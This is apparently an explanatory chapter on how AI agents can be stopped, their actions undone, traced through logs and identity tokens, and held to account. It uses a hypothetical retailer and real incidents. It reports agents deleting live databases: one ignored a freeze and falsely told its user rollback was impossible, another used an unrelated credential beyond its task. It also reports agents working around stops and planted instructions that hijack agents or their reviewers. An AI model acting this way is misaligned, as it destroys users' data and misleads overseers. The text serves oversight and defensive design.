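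People may also fail to use a control that works. Perez recounts how a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. For more than twenty minutes, passengers went by without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was free to use. The man later died. The retailer's employee would face a less obvious danger, and a false alarm would waste her colleagues' time. She is more likely to act if her manager has already told her that she may stop the agent without asking anyone.

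Perez had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents to find out how often people stop harmful AI systems. The analysis found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical for agentic systems and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. The 80% is not the failure rate of stop buttons, because if somebody halts an agent before it does any damage, there may be no incident to report.

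### What keeps running and what is left half done

Work that an agent has started may continue after the agent stops. If the retailer's agent has divided the 5,000 pairs of records among ten helper agents, each may run as a separate process and keep merging after the main agent has stopped. The email service may also have accepted 400 messages that it will send even if the agent is no longer running. To stop the job completely, the employee has to end the helpers, empty the email queue and cancel any later runs the agent has scheduled. If emails are held for ten minutes before sending, they will still go out unless someone clears them before the hold expires.

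Perez also warns that many parties share control of an agent, and that a stop at one point may leave activity running elsewhere. He considers it new that a sufficiently capable agent can work around an attempt to stop it, but divided control can cause trouble even when an agent does not do this. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved some 700 of about 1,200 OpenAI agents. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its systems but could not switch them off.

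Stopping in the middle of an operation can leave data inconsistent. To merge two customer records, for example, software might move the orders from one to the other, combine the loyalty points and then delete the spare record. If the process ends after the orders have moved, the spare record still holds its loyalty points but not its orders.

Most databases can prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or all fail. But a transaction normally covers only one database. If the email goes out and the process ends before the transaction completes, the customer receives confirmation of a merge that never happened. Transactions don't help with the job as a whole either. After 1,200 merges, every record may be technically sound, while the first quarter of the database follows a faulty matching rule and the rest does not.

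Perez contrasts an escalator, which anyone can generally stop safely at any moment, with a process plant, which operators have to shut down in sequence. An agent that works across several systems is more like the plant. The retailer therefore needs an ordinary stop, which completes the current merge, halts the helpers and clears the queue. This is close to what the EU AI Act means by coming to a halt in a safe state. The retailer also needs an emergency stop, which cuts off everything at once, for an agent that is doing serious damage or does not respond to the ordinary stop. The emergency stop may leave a merge broken, but repairing one merge takes less work than repairing a thousand more.

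### Ways of undoing an action

An action is reversible if people can fully undo its effects with tolerable expense and effort. An organisation has several ways to undo changes to data it holds itself.

Version control keeps earlier versions of a set of files so programmers can compare and restore them. But it covers only the files and versions that somebody has saved to it, and an agent with enough access can overwrite the shared history.

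A backup is a copy of the data from a particular moment, so restoring it also removes every legitimate change made since then. If the retailer made its last backup at midnight and the agent goes wrong at noon, restoring the backup would lose the morning's orders. Point-in-time recovery reduces this loss by continuously saving a log of changes, which staff can use to rebuild the database as it was just before the mistake. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, offers both methods and warns in *Back Up and Restore Postgres* that a backup nobody has restored is unverified.

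With staged changes, the system holds an agent's changes in a batch and applies them only after a person has reviewed them all. A bad batch is easy to discard because none of it has taken effect. But staging is a form of approval, and a tired reviewer can approve a batch as carelessly as a single request.

With delayed deletion, the system marks data as deleted but keeps it for a set period, which is 48 hours on Railway. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening, the period ends at six on Sunday, before most people are back at work. Data that is still stored may also be hard to recover. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a forum post by a Railway customer, describes a failed attempt to reach data that was still within its 48 hours. This is only one post, and the customer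 may have made a mistake, but it is a good reason to practise recovery in advance.

When nobody can restore the earlier state, the organisation may still be able to take a compensating action to offset the original one, such as a refund, a correction or an apology. The original effects do not disappear. For example, a customer whom the agent charged twice may get a refund but still have paid an overdraft fee.

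Sent messages, disclosed data and payments can usually only be compensated for, because someone else now has the message, data or money. Once an email arrives, the recipient has a copy that the retailer cannot delete. If it contains another customer's address, the recipient may agree to delete it, but may already have read or forwarded it. The retailer may recover a payment if the bank or the recipient cooperates, but the recipient may have spent the money.

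Even a change to the retailer's own records becomes harder to undo over time. Suppose the agent merges the accounts of a father and son, and the son then places two orders from the merged account. To separate the accounts, somebody has to work out who placed those orders. The retailer can make this easier by keeping both original records and noting where each order came from, but it can't avoid the problem entirely while customers keep using their accounts.

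In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, for example because they sent an email to a customer. A model classified the calls from limited context, and the sample overrepresents programming jobs with long series of small edits. The figure is reassuring about agents in general, but it is a poor guide to any particular one. The retailer's agent, for example, sends an email for every merge, so about half of its changes would be irreversible.

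### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people build software by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

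According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote on 19 July that the agent had then told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback feature that explicitly includes database changes, so better information was available than the agent gave him.

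The recovery method had worked all along, but a more trusting user might never have tried it, or might even have started rebuilding the database by hand and overwritten recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. After an accident, checking the documentation or asking the company that runs the system is safer than relying on the agent that caused the damage.

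Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback systems and add a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation matters most because it would block such a deletion even if the agent ignored a freeze.

The second case began on Friday 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how Cursor, a programming agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that its credentials did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. It searched for a credential that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that credential to manage web addresses,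 but it gave access to everything in the account.

The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, which programs use to give Railway commands. Railway's software required no confirmation, and the live database was deleted in nine seconds. The volume's backups appeared to have been deleted too. The most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

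Railway had restored the database by Sunday, as both Crane and Railway's chief executive confirmed to Leib (2026) for *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The restoration took about thirty minutes once the two men were in contact. According to Railway's explanation in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. Although Crane was an angry customer who had consulted lawyers and Railway had a product to defend, they agree on the main events.

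Nobody could have watched closely enough to prevent this, because the damage was complete in nine seconds and could not be stopped once the request had gone through. PocketOS could only try to undo it. That worked, but too late for the customers at the rental counters on Saturday, which shows that a reversible action can still do harm before it is reversed.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion reversible. Anyone who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway knew about the difference. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee explained in *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. Railway had built the delay for people, who mostly use the website, while agents tend to use the API. It has since extended the delay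 to the API. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says this is so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" can't destroy data with one request.

### Triggers and safe states

Gardhouse and colleagues object to kill switches because nobody can foresee every trigger for an agent in a novel situation. This applies only to automatic switches, but it is still a serious objection because a person with a stop button is far too slow for an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds.

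Failing to foresee a problem does less damage if the switch responds to effects rather than causes. Nobody at PocketOS foresaw that mismatched credentials would lead an agent to delete a volume, but it was easy to foresee that deleting a live database would be disastrous whatever the reason. A rule that held all such requests would have been enough. Similarly, the retailer could have the software check each batch of 100 merges and halt the agent if more than two join customers with different dates of birth, without having to predict every way matching can go wrong. At 300 merges a minute, the switch would catch a badly faulty rule in about 20 seconds, after 100 merges instead of 1,200.

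The objection still holds for harm that looks like ordinary work. If most records have no date of birth, a father and son at the same address would not trigger the switch. Strict triggers also cause false alarms, and staff who keep restarting an agent after false alarms may stop asking why it halted.

Gardhouse and colleagues also object that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken consequential and irreversible actions. For data in an organisation's own systems, the last complete and correct version is usually a reasonable candidate. Lemkin and Crane both got their databases back. But that version may be old. Crane's three-month-old backup was well defined, and restoring it still left his customers without their bookings.

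Gardhouse and colleagues are right about emails, payments and disclosures, because there is no earlier state to return to. This is a strong argument for holding such actions until somebody has checked them or a delay has passed. But most of what agents do, at least in programming, appears to be reversible, so the argument against stop buttons and rollback in general is much weaker.

Few rules cover what should happen after a stop. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. Before the retailer restarts its agent, somebody has to fix the matching rule and find out which of the 1,200 merges were wrong, which requires a record of what the agent did.

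## Traceability: reconstructing who did what

The retailer needs an audit trail to find the wrong merges among those 1,200. An audit trail is a record from which others can reconstruct what a system did and on whose authority. An action is traceable if an investigator can establish which system took it, who instructed the system, what permission it acted under, what information it used, what effect the action had, and who could have stopped it.

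Tracing what an agent did is a separate task from explaining the model's reasoning. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) defines visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and distinguishes it from explainability, which concerns whether anyone can understand why a system generated a particular output. The retailer may never learn why its model treated two men as one customer, but if it can establish that the agent merged their records without reading their dates of birth, it knows enough to separate the accounts and change the matching rule.

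### One entry in the log

Suppose the agent merges the accounts of a 38-year-old man and his 71-year-old father, who live at the same address. A good log entry for that merge, number 1,204 in the log, might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the retailer loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Saturday 12 September 2026, 02:14:07 | The order of events, such as whether somebody changed the matching rule before or after the merge |
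| System | Merge agent, copy 3, with its model version and matching rule 7 | A way to find other merges by the same copy or under the same rule |
| Instruction | Job 118, "merge duplicate customers", from R. Maes in sales | The person who set the task, and her exact words |
| Permission | Token 52, in which Maes lets copy 3 merge customer records until Sunday midnight | Whether the agent made a mistake within its authority or acted outside it |
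| Information | Surname and address in both records, but no dates of birth | A reason to suspect the matching rule and not a mistyped record |
| Action | Merge record 20817 into record 11946 | Which two customers the error affects |
| Effect | Six orders moved, copies of both original records saved, one email queued | What staff have to move back, and whether a customer has heard about the merge |
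| Oversight | No approval required; T. Aubry on duty with access to the stop control | Whether anybody approved the merge, and who could have stopped the job |

When an employee merges two records by hand, her manager can later ask her what she looked at. Nobody remembers a merge made by the agent, so the log has to record what the employee would have remembered. An ordinary database log usually covers the time, the account and the change, and the retailer would have to add most of the rest. Even then, the last field shows that Aubry was on duty but not whether she was watching.

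The information field also matters if somebody has tampered with the agent's input. Guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies, as reported by the trade news site Enterprise Security Tech, includes scenarios in which a compromised agent approves payments or changes contracts while appearing legitimate in the audit log. If a customer had used a notes field to tell the agent to merge two accounts, every other field in the log entry could look normal. An investigator could trace the merge to the note only from a record of what the agent had read. NIST is considering how to track where an agent's prompts and data come from, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the concept paper for a planned project.

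A log of an agent's actions can still omit the decision to loosen its approval rules. Joshi and colleagues cite an account of financial firms that relaxed their agents' confirmation rules step by step, until the agents had the powers of high-risk systems while the firms still governed them as cautious pilots. When somebody later challenged a decision, no team could reconstruct who had authorised it. If the retailer first required approval for every merge, then for every tenth and finally for none, entry 1,204 would correctly show that the merge needed no approval. An investigator would need a log of changes to the agent's settings to find out who dropped the requirement.

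### How a trail breaks

The audit trail can become unreliable as soon as the agent logs in. Suppose Maes gives the agent her own username and password, and it merges two accounts at 02:14 on a Saturday while she is asleep. The database records that R. Maes merged them, and she can't use the log to prove otherwise. If she had secretly moved a stranger's loyalty points into her own account, she could equally blame the agent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, describes this credential sharing as already common. Sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that a person cannot credibly deny an action. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under her account causes the same problem.

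A software access key doesn't identify who used it, since anyone who holds the key can use it. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database used a key that the company had created for managing web addresses. If the log had recorded only the key, an investigator would have looked into the management of web addresses instead of the agent's task.

Delegation between agents can also leave an action with no recorded link to a person. If the main agent orders a helper to delete the leftover records, the helper's log lists the main agent as the source of the instruction. The main agent's log does not include the deletions if it covers only that agent's own changes to the database. Neither log connects the deletions to Maes, who set the merging job and never asked for deletions. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, call every such handover a potential accountability gap, because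 organisations rarely verify these chains of delegation cryptographically or assign responsibility for them. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created another agent. This is less of a problem if the retailer's own software starts the helpers, since it can record each start.

Often no single company has the whole trail. The laboratory that runs the model has the text it produced, the software firm has the tool calls, the database has the changes and the email service has the deliveries. Chan and colleagues note that the company running an AI system can generally access all the system's outputs, while a tool's provider sees only the activity involving its own service. The company running the system may also choose not to keep the inputs, to protect users' privacy. To join these records, an investigator needs an identifier that appears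 in all of them, and needs to request them before anyone deletes their part. Hugging Face, for instance, could not tell from its own systems whose agents had broken in.

Finally, the agent may be able to change its own log. An agent with access to the folder where the log is stored might delete the log to free up disk space, without any intention to deceive. The software that runs the tool calls should therefore write the log and store it where none of the agent's credentials work.

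### The agent's own account

If the log is incomplete, somebody will probably ask the agent what happened. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that an agent asked to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to confabulate, giving a plausible account that does not match how it reached the decision. The model generates its answer from the text in its context at the time. If the software has shortened a long conversation, that text may no longer include the original instruction.

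Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. The PocketOS agent "confessed in writing" to destroying the data, according to the title of Crane's article. A confession is the same kind of evidence as a denial, though people may find it more convincing. The model produced it in response to a question, and might have produced an excuse if the question had been worded differently.

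Reasoning the model wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence, because nobody's later question influenced it. But Shavit and colleagues cite early research in which models did not always rely on the reasoning they had written. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, so the extent of the problem may have changed too. An investigator can still compare the model's statements with the log. If the agent wrote that it had compared both men's dates of birth, and the log shows it never requested them, the statement is false. If it did request them, the statement may be true, but the log doesn't prove that the dates affected the decision.

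### Identifiers that lead to somebody

Shavit and colleagues suggested giving each running copy of an agent a unique identifier, similar to a business registration, with information on who is accountable for that copy. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) develops this idea by analogy with aircraft, where an identifier picks out one Boeing 747 and also leads to information about others of its type. Copies need separate identifiers because they can have different users, tools and instructions. If only copy 3 of the retailer's agent used a faulty rule, the retailer needs to find the merges that copy 3 made. According to *IDs for AI Systems*, identifiers are most warranted where a system makes financial transactions or contacts real people, as the retailer's agent does when it emails a customer.

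An identifier is of little use unless it leads to a person or company. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this link identity binding. Somebody verifies the identity of a person or company and then links it to the agent or its actions, much as a registry links a licence plate to a driver. A customer who received a stranger's details could then report the agent's identifier, and whoever ran the system could trace it to the retailer. The identifier could also carry certificates, which are verified claims about the agent, such as which tools it can access.

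However, if the identifier is only a label attached to a message, somebody can remove it. The scheme also depends on wide adoption, because an identifier is useless to a recipient whose software doesn't recognise it. A company can adopt stop controls and rollback without waiting for others, which may be a reason to build those first.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents that have no identifier. An investigating authority puts distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the agent's vendor then searches its records for that text to find the owner. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them. To counter evasion, the paper proposes canaries that carry the signal in their meaning, so that they survive paraphrasing and an agent that filters them out does worse at its task. This method doesn't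 require registering every agent in advance, but it does require a cooperative vendor with searchable records, so it would probably fail against someone who runs a model on their own computer.

### Recording who delegated what

An identifier shows which agent acted, but not what anyone had allowed it to do. A delegation credential records that permission in a form other systems can check. In the retailer's case, it could work like this:

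1. Maes logs in to the retailer's identity server and assigns the merging job to copy 3.
2. The server issues a token, a small digital document that names Maes and copy 3, permits merging in the customer database and expires on Sunday at midnight. The server signs the token cryptographically, so any later change to it would be detectable.
3. The database checks the signature and the terms before each merge, and enters the token's number in the log.
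4. If copy 3 passes work to a helper, the helper gets its own token. This one still names Maes, and it can narrow the permission but not widen it.

When the helper then tries to delete the leftover records, the database blocks the deletion and logs the attempt under Maes's job. According to NIST, much of this is possible with existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which many services use to give one program limited access to another. Newer specifications, including one for "transaction tokens", are meant to carry the original permission along a chain of people and agents and reduce it at each step.

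Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions have asked NIST for records that clearly separate what a human intended from what an agent did. Tokens provide only part of this separation. The token proves that Maes delegated the merging of customer records, but not that she would have wanted this merge. Approvals have the same limit, because the log records a careless click as a valid approval. NIST warns that approvals given out of habit undermine the accountability they were meant to provide.

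NIST has not yet settled how organisations should do this. In their February 2026 paper, Booth and colleagues mostly ask questions, including how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation. Galluzzo reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of them and is still collecting comments, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project will begin with agents inside organisations and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It may therefore help the retailer control its own agent well before it helps Joy Okafor find out whose agent has emailed her.

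### Logs that reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to its entries. The usual method relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a piece of text and that changes if even one character of the text changes. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later edited entry 1,203, its hash would no longer match the one stored in entry 1,204.

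An intruder who controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash and hide the edit. The retailer can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, such as its auditor. But a chain of hashes cannot reveal an action that nobody logged.

Joshi and colleagues built a system with an append-only log, but they acknowledge that the log is not tamper-evident. The system also records a hash of the rules in force at each decision, so an investigator can identify which version applied.

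*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a signed receipt for every action. Before the agent acts, a separate service checks the action against the delegation, the owner's rules and a description of what the action does on the target site. The receipt identifies the version of each, and both the agent and the service sign it. An auditor can later rerun the decision to see whether the same rules give the same result.

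This assumes that the signing keys stay secret, that every consequential action goes through the service, and that the receipts reach a tamper-evident store. An attacker would have good reason to undermine any of these assumptions. A receipt also proves only that the software applied the rules, so if the owner's rules allow the faulty matching, the receipt for the father and son will still be valid.

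### Registers of agents

A company also needs to know which agents it has. A register can list each agent with its purpose, its access and the employee responsible for it. Such lists are hard to keep complete. NIST observes that agents installed on employees' own computers are difficult to manage centrally. According to figures cited by Kurtz and Krawiecka, companies have more than 80 machine identities for every human one, counting ordinary automated accounts as well as agents. The retailer could keep its register up to date more easily if the identity server refused to issue tokens to unregistered agents.

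Public registers so far describe products. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) compiled the first public database of deployed agents, *The AI Agent Index*, and found that developers generally provided ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety. Its successor, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, is more detailed, partly because even basic questions, such as which domains agents are deployed in, had no clear answers. An index like this can help someone look up the software firm's agent, but not discover that the retailer uses it. It is more helpful to buyers, because it shows that most of the listed agents lack a documented, detailed record of their actions. A company that needs an audit trail should therefore ask about it before choosing a product.

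*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes this sort of shared infrastructure as increasingly important for security and monitoring, but less mature for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

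These duties will cover the retailer's hiring agent from December 2027, but probably not its record-merging agent. The Act does not specify most of what the hiring agent's log must contain. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. A hiring log with the time and score of each rejection might therefore comply without showing who instructed the agent or what it had permission to do. The draft European standard on logging may narrow this gap.

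The words "under their control" limit this duty, since several companies can each hold part of the trail. The provider of the hiring agent has a similar duty for the logs it controls. The laboratory that supplies only the underlying model has no such duty under these provisions, even though it may have the only copy of what the model wrote. Time limits are another weakness. An applicant whom the agent rejects in January may not learn until September that the agent mishandled foreign degrees, and by then the retailer may have lawfully deleted the logs.

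### Privacy and surveillance

The log's information field is among the most useful to an investigator and among the most intrusive. If it contained the full text of everything the agent read, the retailer would have a second copy of thousands of customers' details, perhaps with weaker protection than the database. It would also have to find and delete those copies when a customer was entitled to erasure. Logs are also, according to NIST, among the places where organisations leave keys and tokens unprotected, and an agent that finds a key in a log may use it.

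Joshi and colleagues reduce the exposure by logging attribute names but not their values. In the merging job, the log would show that the agent had read both addresses, without giving either. An investigator could tell from this that the agent never looked at a date of birth, but not that it misread one. The retailer could store the values separately for a few months and let only investigators open them. This seems a reasonable compromise for customer records, although it would be harder to justify for medical notes.

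Logs also record the people who use agents. Shavit and colleagues worry that users will censor themselves if they do not know who will read their sessions, and that authoritarian governments could use monitoring to control people. Identifiers increase these risks because they link separate activities. If one person's agent contacts a clinic, a trade union and a divorce lawyer under the same identifier, anyone who obtains all three records learns a lot about that person.

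For this reason, Shavit and colleagues would keep identification optional in many settings but let the other party demand it when the stakes are high, for example before a payment or access to private data. Chan and colleagues, in their 2025 work on infrastructure, stress that an agent can be bound to an identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. This protects people from the clinic and the lawyer, but the intermediary then holds a list that governments and thieves would want.

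The strength of the objection depends on whose agent it is. A private person asking about a clinic has a good claim to anonymity. But the retailer is a business that writes to thousands of people about their own accounts, and it has no obvious legitimate interest in hiding that the agent is its own.

### Logs that nobody reads

A complete log provides oversight only if someone uses it to stop or correct something. The retailer's job produces 10,000 log entries, one for each merge and each email. Shavit and colleagues expected that users would often lack the time to read such logs, and suggested having a second AI system review the first one's activity. But a planted instruction that takes over the agent may also take over the second system when it reads that instruction in the log.

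Searching the log for specific warning signs is a more limited method and is harder to mislead. The retailer could list every merge for which the agent did not read both dates of birth, and have staff check those first. The search takes seconds, but somebody has to think of it, and the log has to contain the fields it relies on.

Even an unread log is useful when a complaint arrives. If the son writes in November that his orders have disappeared, an employee can look up record 20817, find the merge and restore the two accounts from their saved copies. She can then search for every other merge that copy 3 made under rule 7 and correct those accounts before their owners notice.

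## Accountability: who answers when an action causes harm

Late one Friday, the retailer's agent asks for permission to run a file called cleanup.py. T. Aubry has answered 211 requests since lunch, and she clicks "approve". The file deletes the order histories of 900 customers, and the last good backup is three weeks old. One customer's washing machine has just broken down, and she can no longer prove that she bought it.

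The log records the request, the click and the deletion, but it doesn't settle who is responsible, partly because "responsible" has several meanings. It can mean having caused the harm, which requires only that the harm would not have happened otherwise. The agent's request, the code in the file, Aubry's click and whoever gave the agent access to order histories all caused the deletion. It can mean being to blame, which is having done wrong without a good excuse and depends on what a person knew and could have done. It can mean having to explain what happened, which is the core of Bovens's definition of accountability and can apply to a company where nobody did anything wrong. It can also mean having to pay, which is liability and can exist without blame. For example, an employer generally has to pay for mistakes employees make in the course of their work, however carefully it trained them.

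Each of these can fall on a different party. Aubry was one cause of the deletion, her manager may deserve most of the blame for giving her so many requests, the retailer owes the customer an explanation, and its insurer may pay.

### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument that nobody may be to blame for what a machine does comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. With ordinary machines, he argues, responsibility follows control, and the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. If someone burns her house down with a candle, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. He thinks this arrangement fails for machines that learn while they operate:

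1. It is just to hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, so its manufacturer cannot predict what it will do. Its operator often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast or has information that she lacks.
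3. Neither of them therefore has enough control over the machine's behaviour.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can argue that the lift had changed its own program since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

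Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the first premise is plausible for blame and much less plausible for explaining harm or paying for it. The head of a hospital may have to explain a death she could not have prevented. A law can also require a company to pay for damage it could not predict, as a cost of running a risky business, without any finding of fault.

As for the second premise, the language models behind most current agents do not learn while they work. The model stays the same between updates, so the retailer can test it in advance. But the same instruction can produce different actions on different days, and anything the agent reads can influence what it does. Nobody at the software firm could have predicted that this agent would ask to run cleanup.py on that Friday. Some of Matthias's other reasons fit agents better, because agents act out of their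 developers' sight and often faster than anyone can follow.

The firm could have predicted that some customer's agent would eventually ask to run something destructive. Although Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts work doesn't rule out any particular error, people need failure rates to decide whether to use a machine at all. So a common reply is that people still control the decision to deploy. The retailer chose to use an agent, allowed it to delete records and relied on one tired employee to catch its mistakes, knowing about as much as companies usually do when they make such decisions.

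Matthias partly anticipates this reply. In a footnote, he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without proper warnings, but he treats that as a separate matter and doubts that a safer alternative always exists. The doubt is reasonable for another of his examples, a program that looks for lung cancer in rural areas with no senior pathologist. It does not apply to the retailer, which could have removed the agent's delete function or had its staff merge the records.

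Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. John Danaher summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace a machine's action to human beings, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fit subject for blame either, it is a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible. The first part fits well with the reply about deployment. The second is less satisfying, because a situation in which nobody is a fit subject for blame is more or less what Matthias meant by a gap. But it does suggest that the customer with the washing machine may need compensation more than she needs someone to blame.

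*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* points out that even if responsibility always stays with human beings, it may be unclear which ones, and it is an open question whether they had enough control.

By deploying the agent, the retailer became responsible for taking a risk, but the risk may have been reasonable. If the retailer had tested the agent thoroughly, restricted its access and then been unlucky, perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept this, comparing AI to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but they object that bridge builders have standards of reasonable care, whereas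 people disagree about how far such standards can be set for AI.

### Several gaps under one name

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that Matthias identified only one of at least four problems:

- In a culpability gap, people have caused harm but all have legitimate excuses. This is Matthias's gap.
- In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an opaque program may be unable to give her patient the reasons for a diagnosis, and Aubry may be unable to tell her manager why the agent wanted to run the file.
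- In a public accountability gap, citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body, for example because a private contractor wrote the software and will not disclose how it works.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to carry it out. The software firm's engineers may never have considered it their job to show what is inside a file before asking somebody to approve it.

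A remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. If an insurance fund paid every customer whose records an agent deleted, Aubry would still have no explanation to give, and the engineers would have little reason to improve the approval screen. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new liability rules are enough by themselves. A more explainable model would not be enough by itself either, since even an excellent explanation of the deletion would not cover the cost of a washing machine.

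They also point out that culpability gaps are older than machine learning. Large bureaucracies and companies have always been able to cause harm for which no individual seems to be at fault.

### Many hands

Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. An AI agent adds more contributors, because several parties shape what it does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists some of the influences on a single action, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the text the model generates, and the output of tools and other agents.

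At least five parties contributed to the deletion at the retailer. The laboratory trained a model that sometimes exceeds its instructions. The software firm designed an approval screen that showed only the file name. The retailer's IT department gave the agent permission to change order histories, which it did not need to do. A manager assigned one person to answer hundreds of requests, and Aubry approved one that she should have refused. Each party can truthfully say that the deletion would not have happened if another had done better.

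Matthias described a different problem, in which the manufacturer and operator have too little control to deserve blame. Here, each of the five parties had some control and could have used it. There may even be too many people who each deserve a little blame. The danger is that nobody acts because every party expects another to fix the problem or take the blame. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for agents may become so diffuse that it loses its effect.

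Disclosure only partly helps. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that requiring providers to share information does not adequately address responsibility spread across a whole chain. If the laboratory had warned the software firm that its model sometimes runs destructive files, and the firm had passed the warning on to the retailer, all three would have known about the risk, but it would still have been unclear who had to act on it. *Find the Gap* adds that people inside such a system rarely have roles that require them to answer to those it harms. For example, the engineer who designed the screen will probably never hear from the customer.

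### The moral crumple zone

Blame for an automated system's failure sometimes falls on a person who had little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots then lost control of the plane. They made errors, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and they had to take over when the speed readings were unreliable.

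Aubry is in a similar position. The log records her approval but not the design of the screen or the number of requests she received. An investigator who reads only that entry will probably blame the loss on her carelessness. Yet people miss most of the dangerous commands in a long series of routine requests, so a company that relies on such approvals can expect them to fail. Matthias's point about manuals applies here too. An approval request can transfer responsibility to the person who answers it only to the extent that it gives her control.

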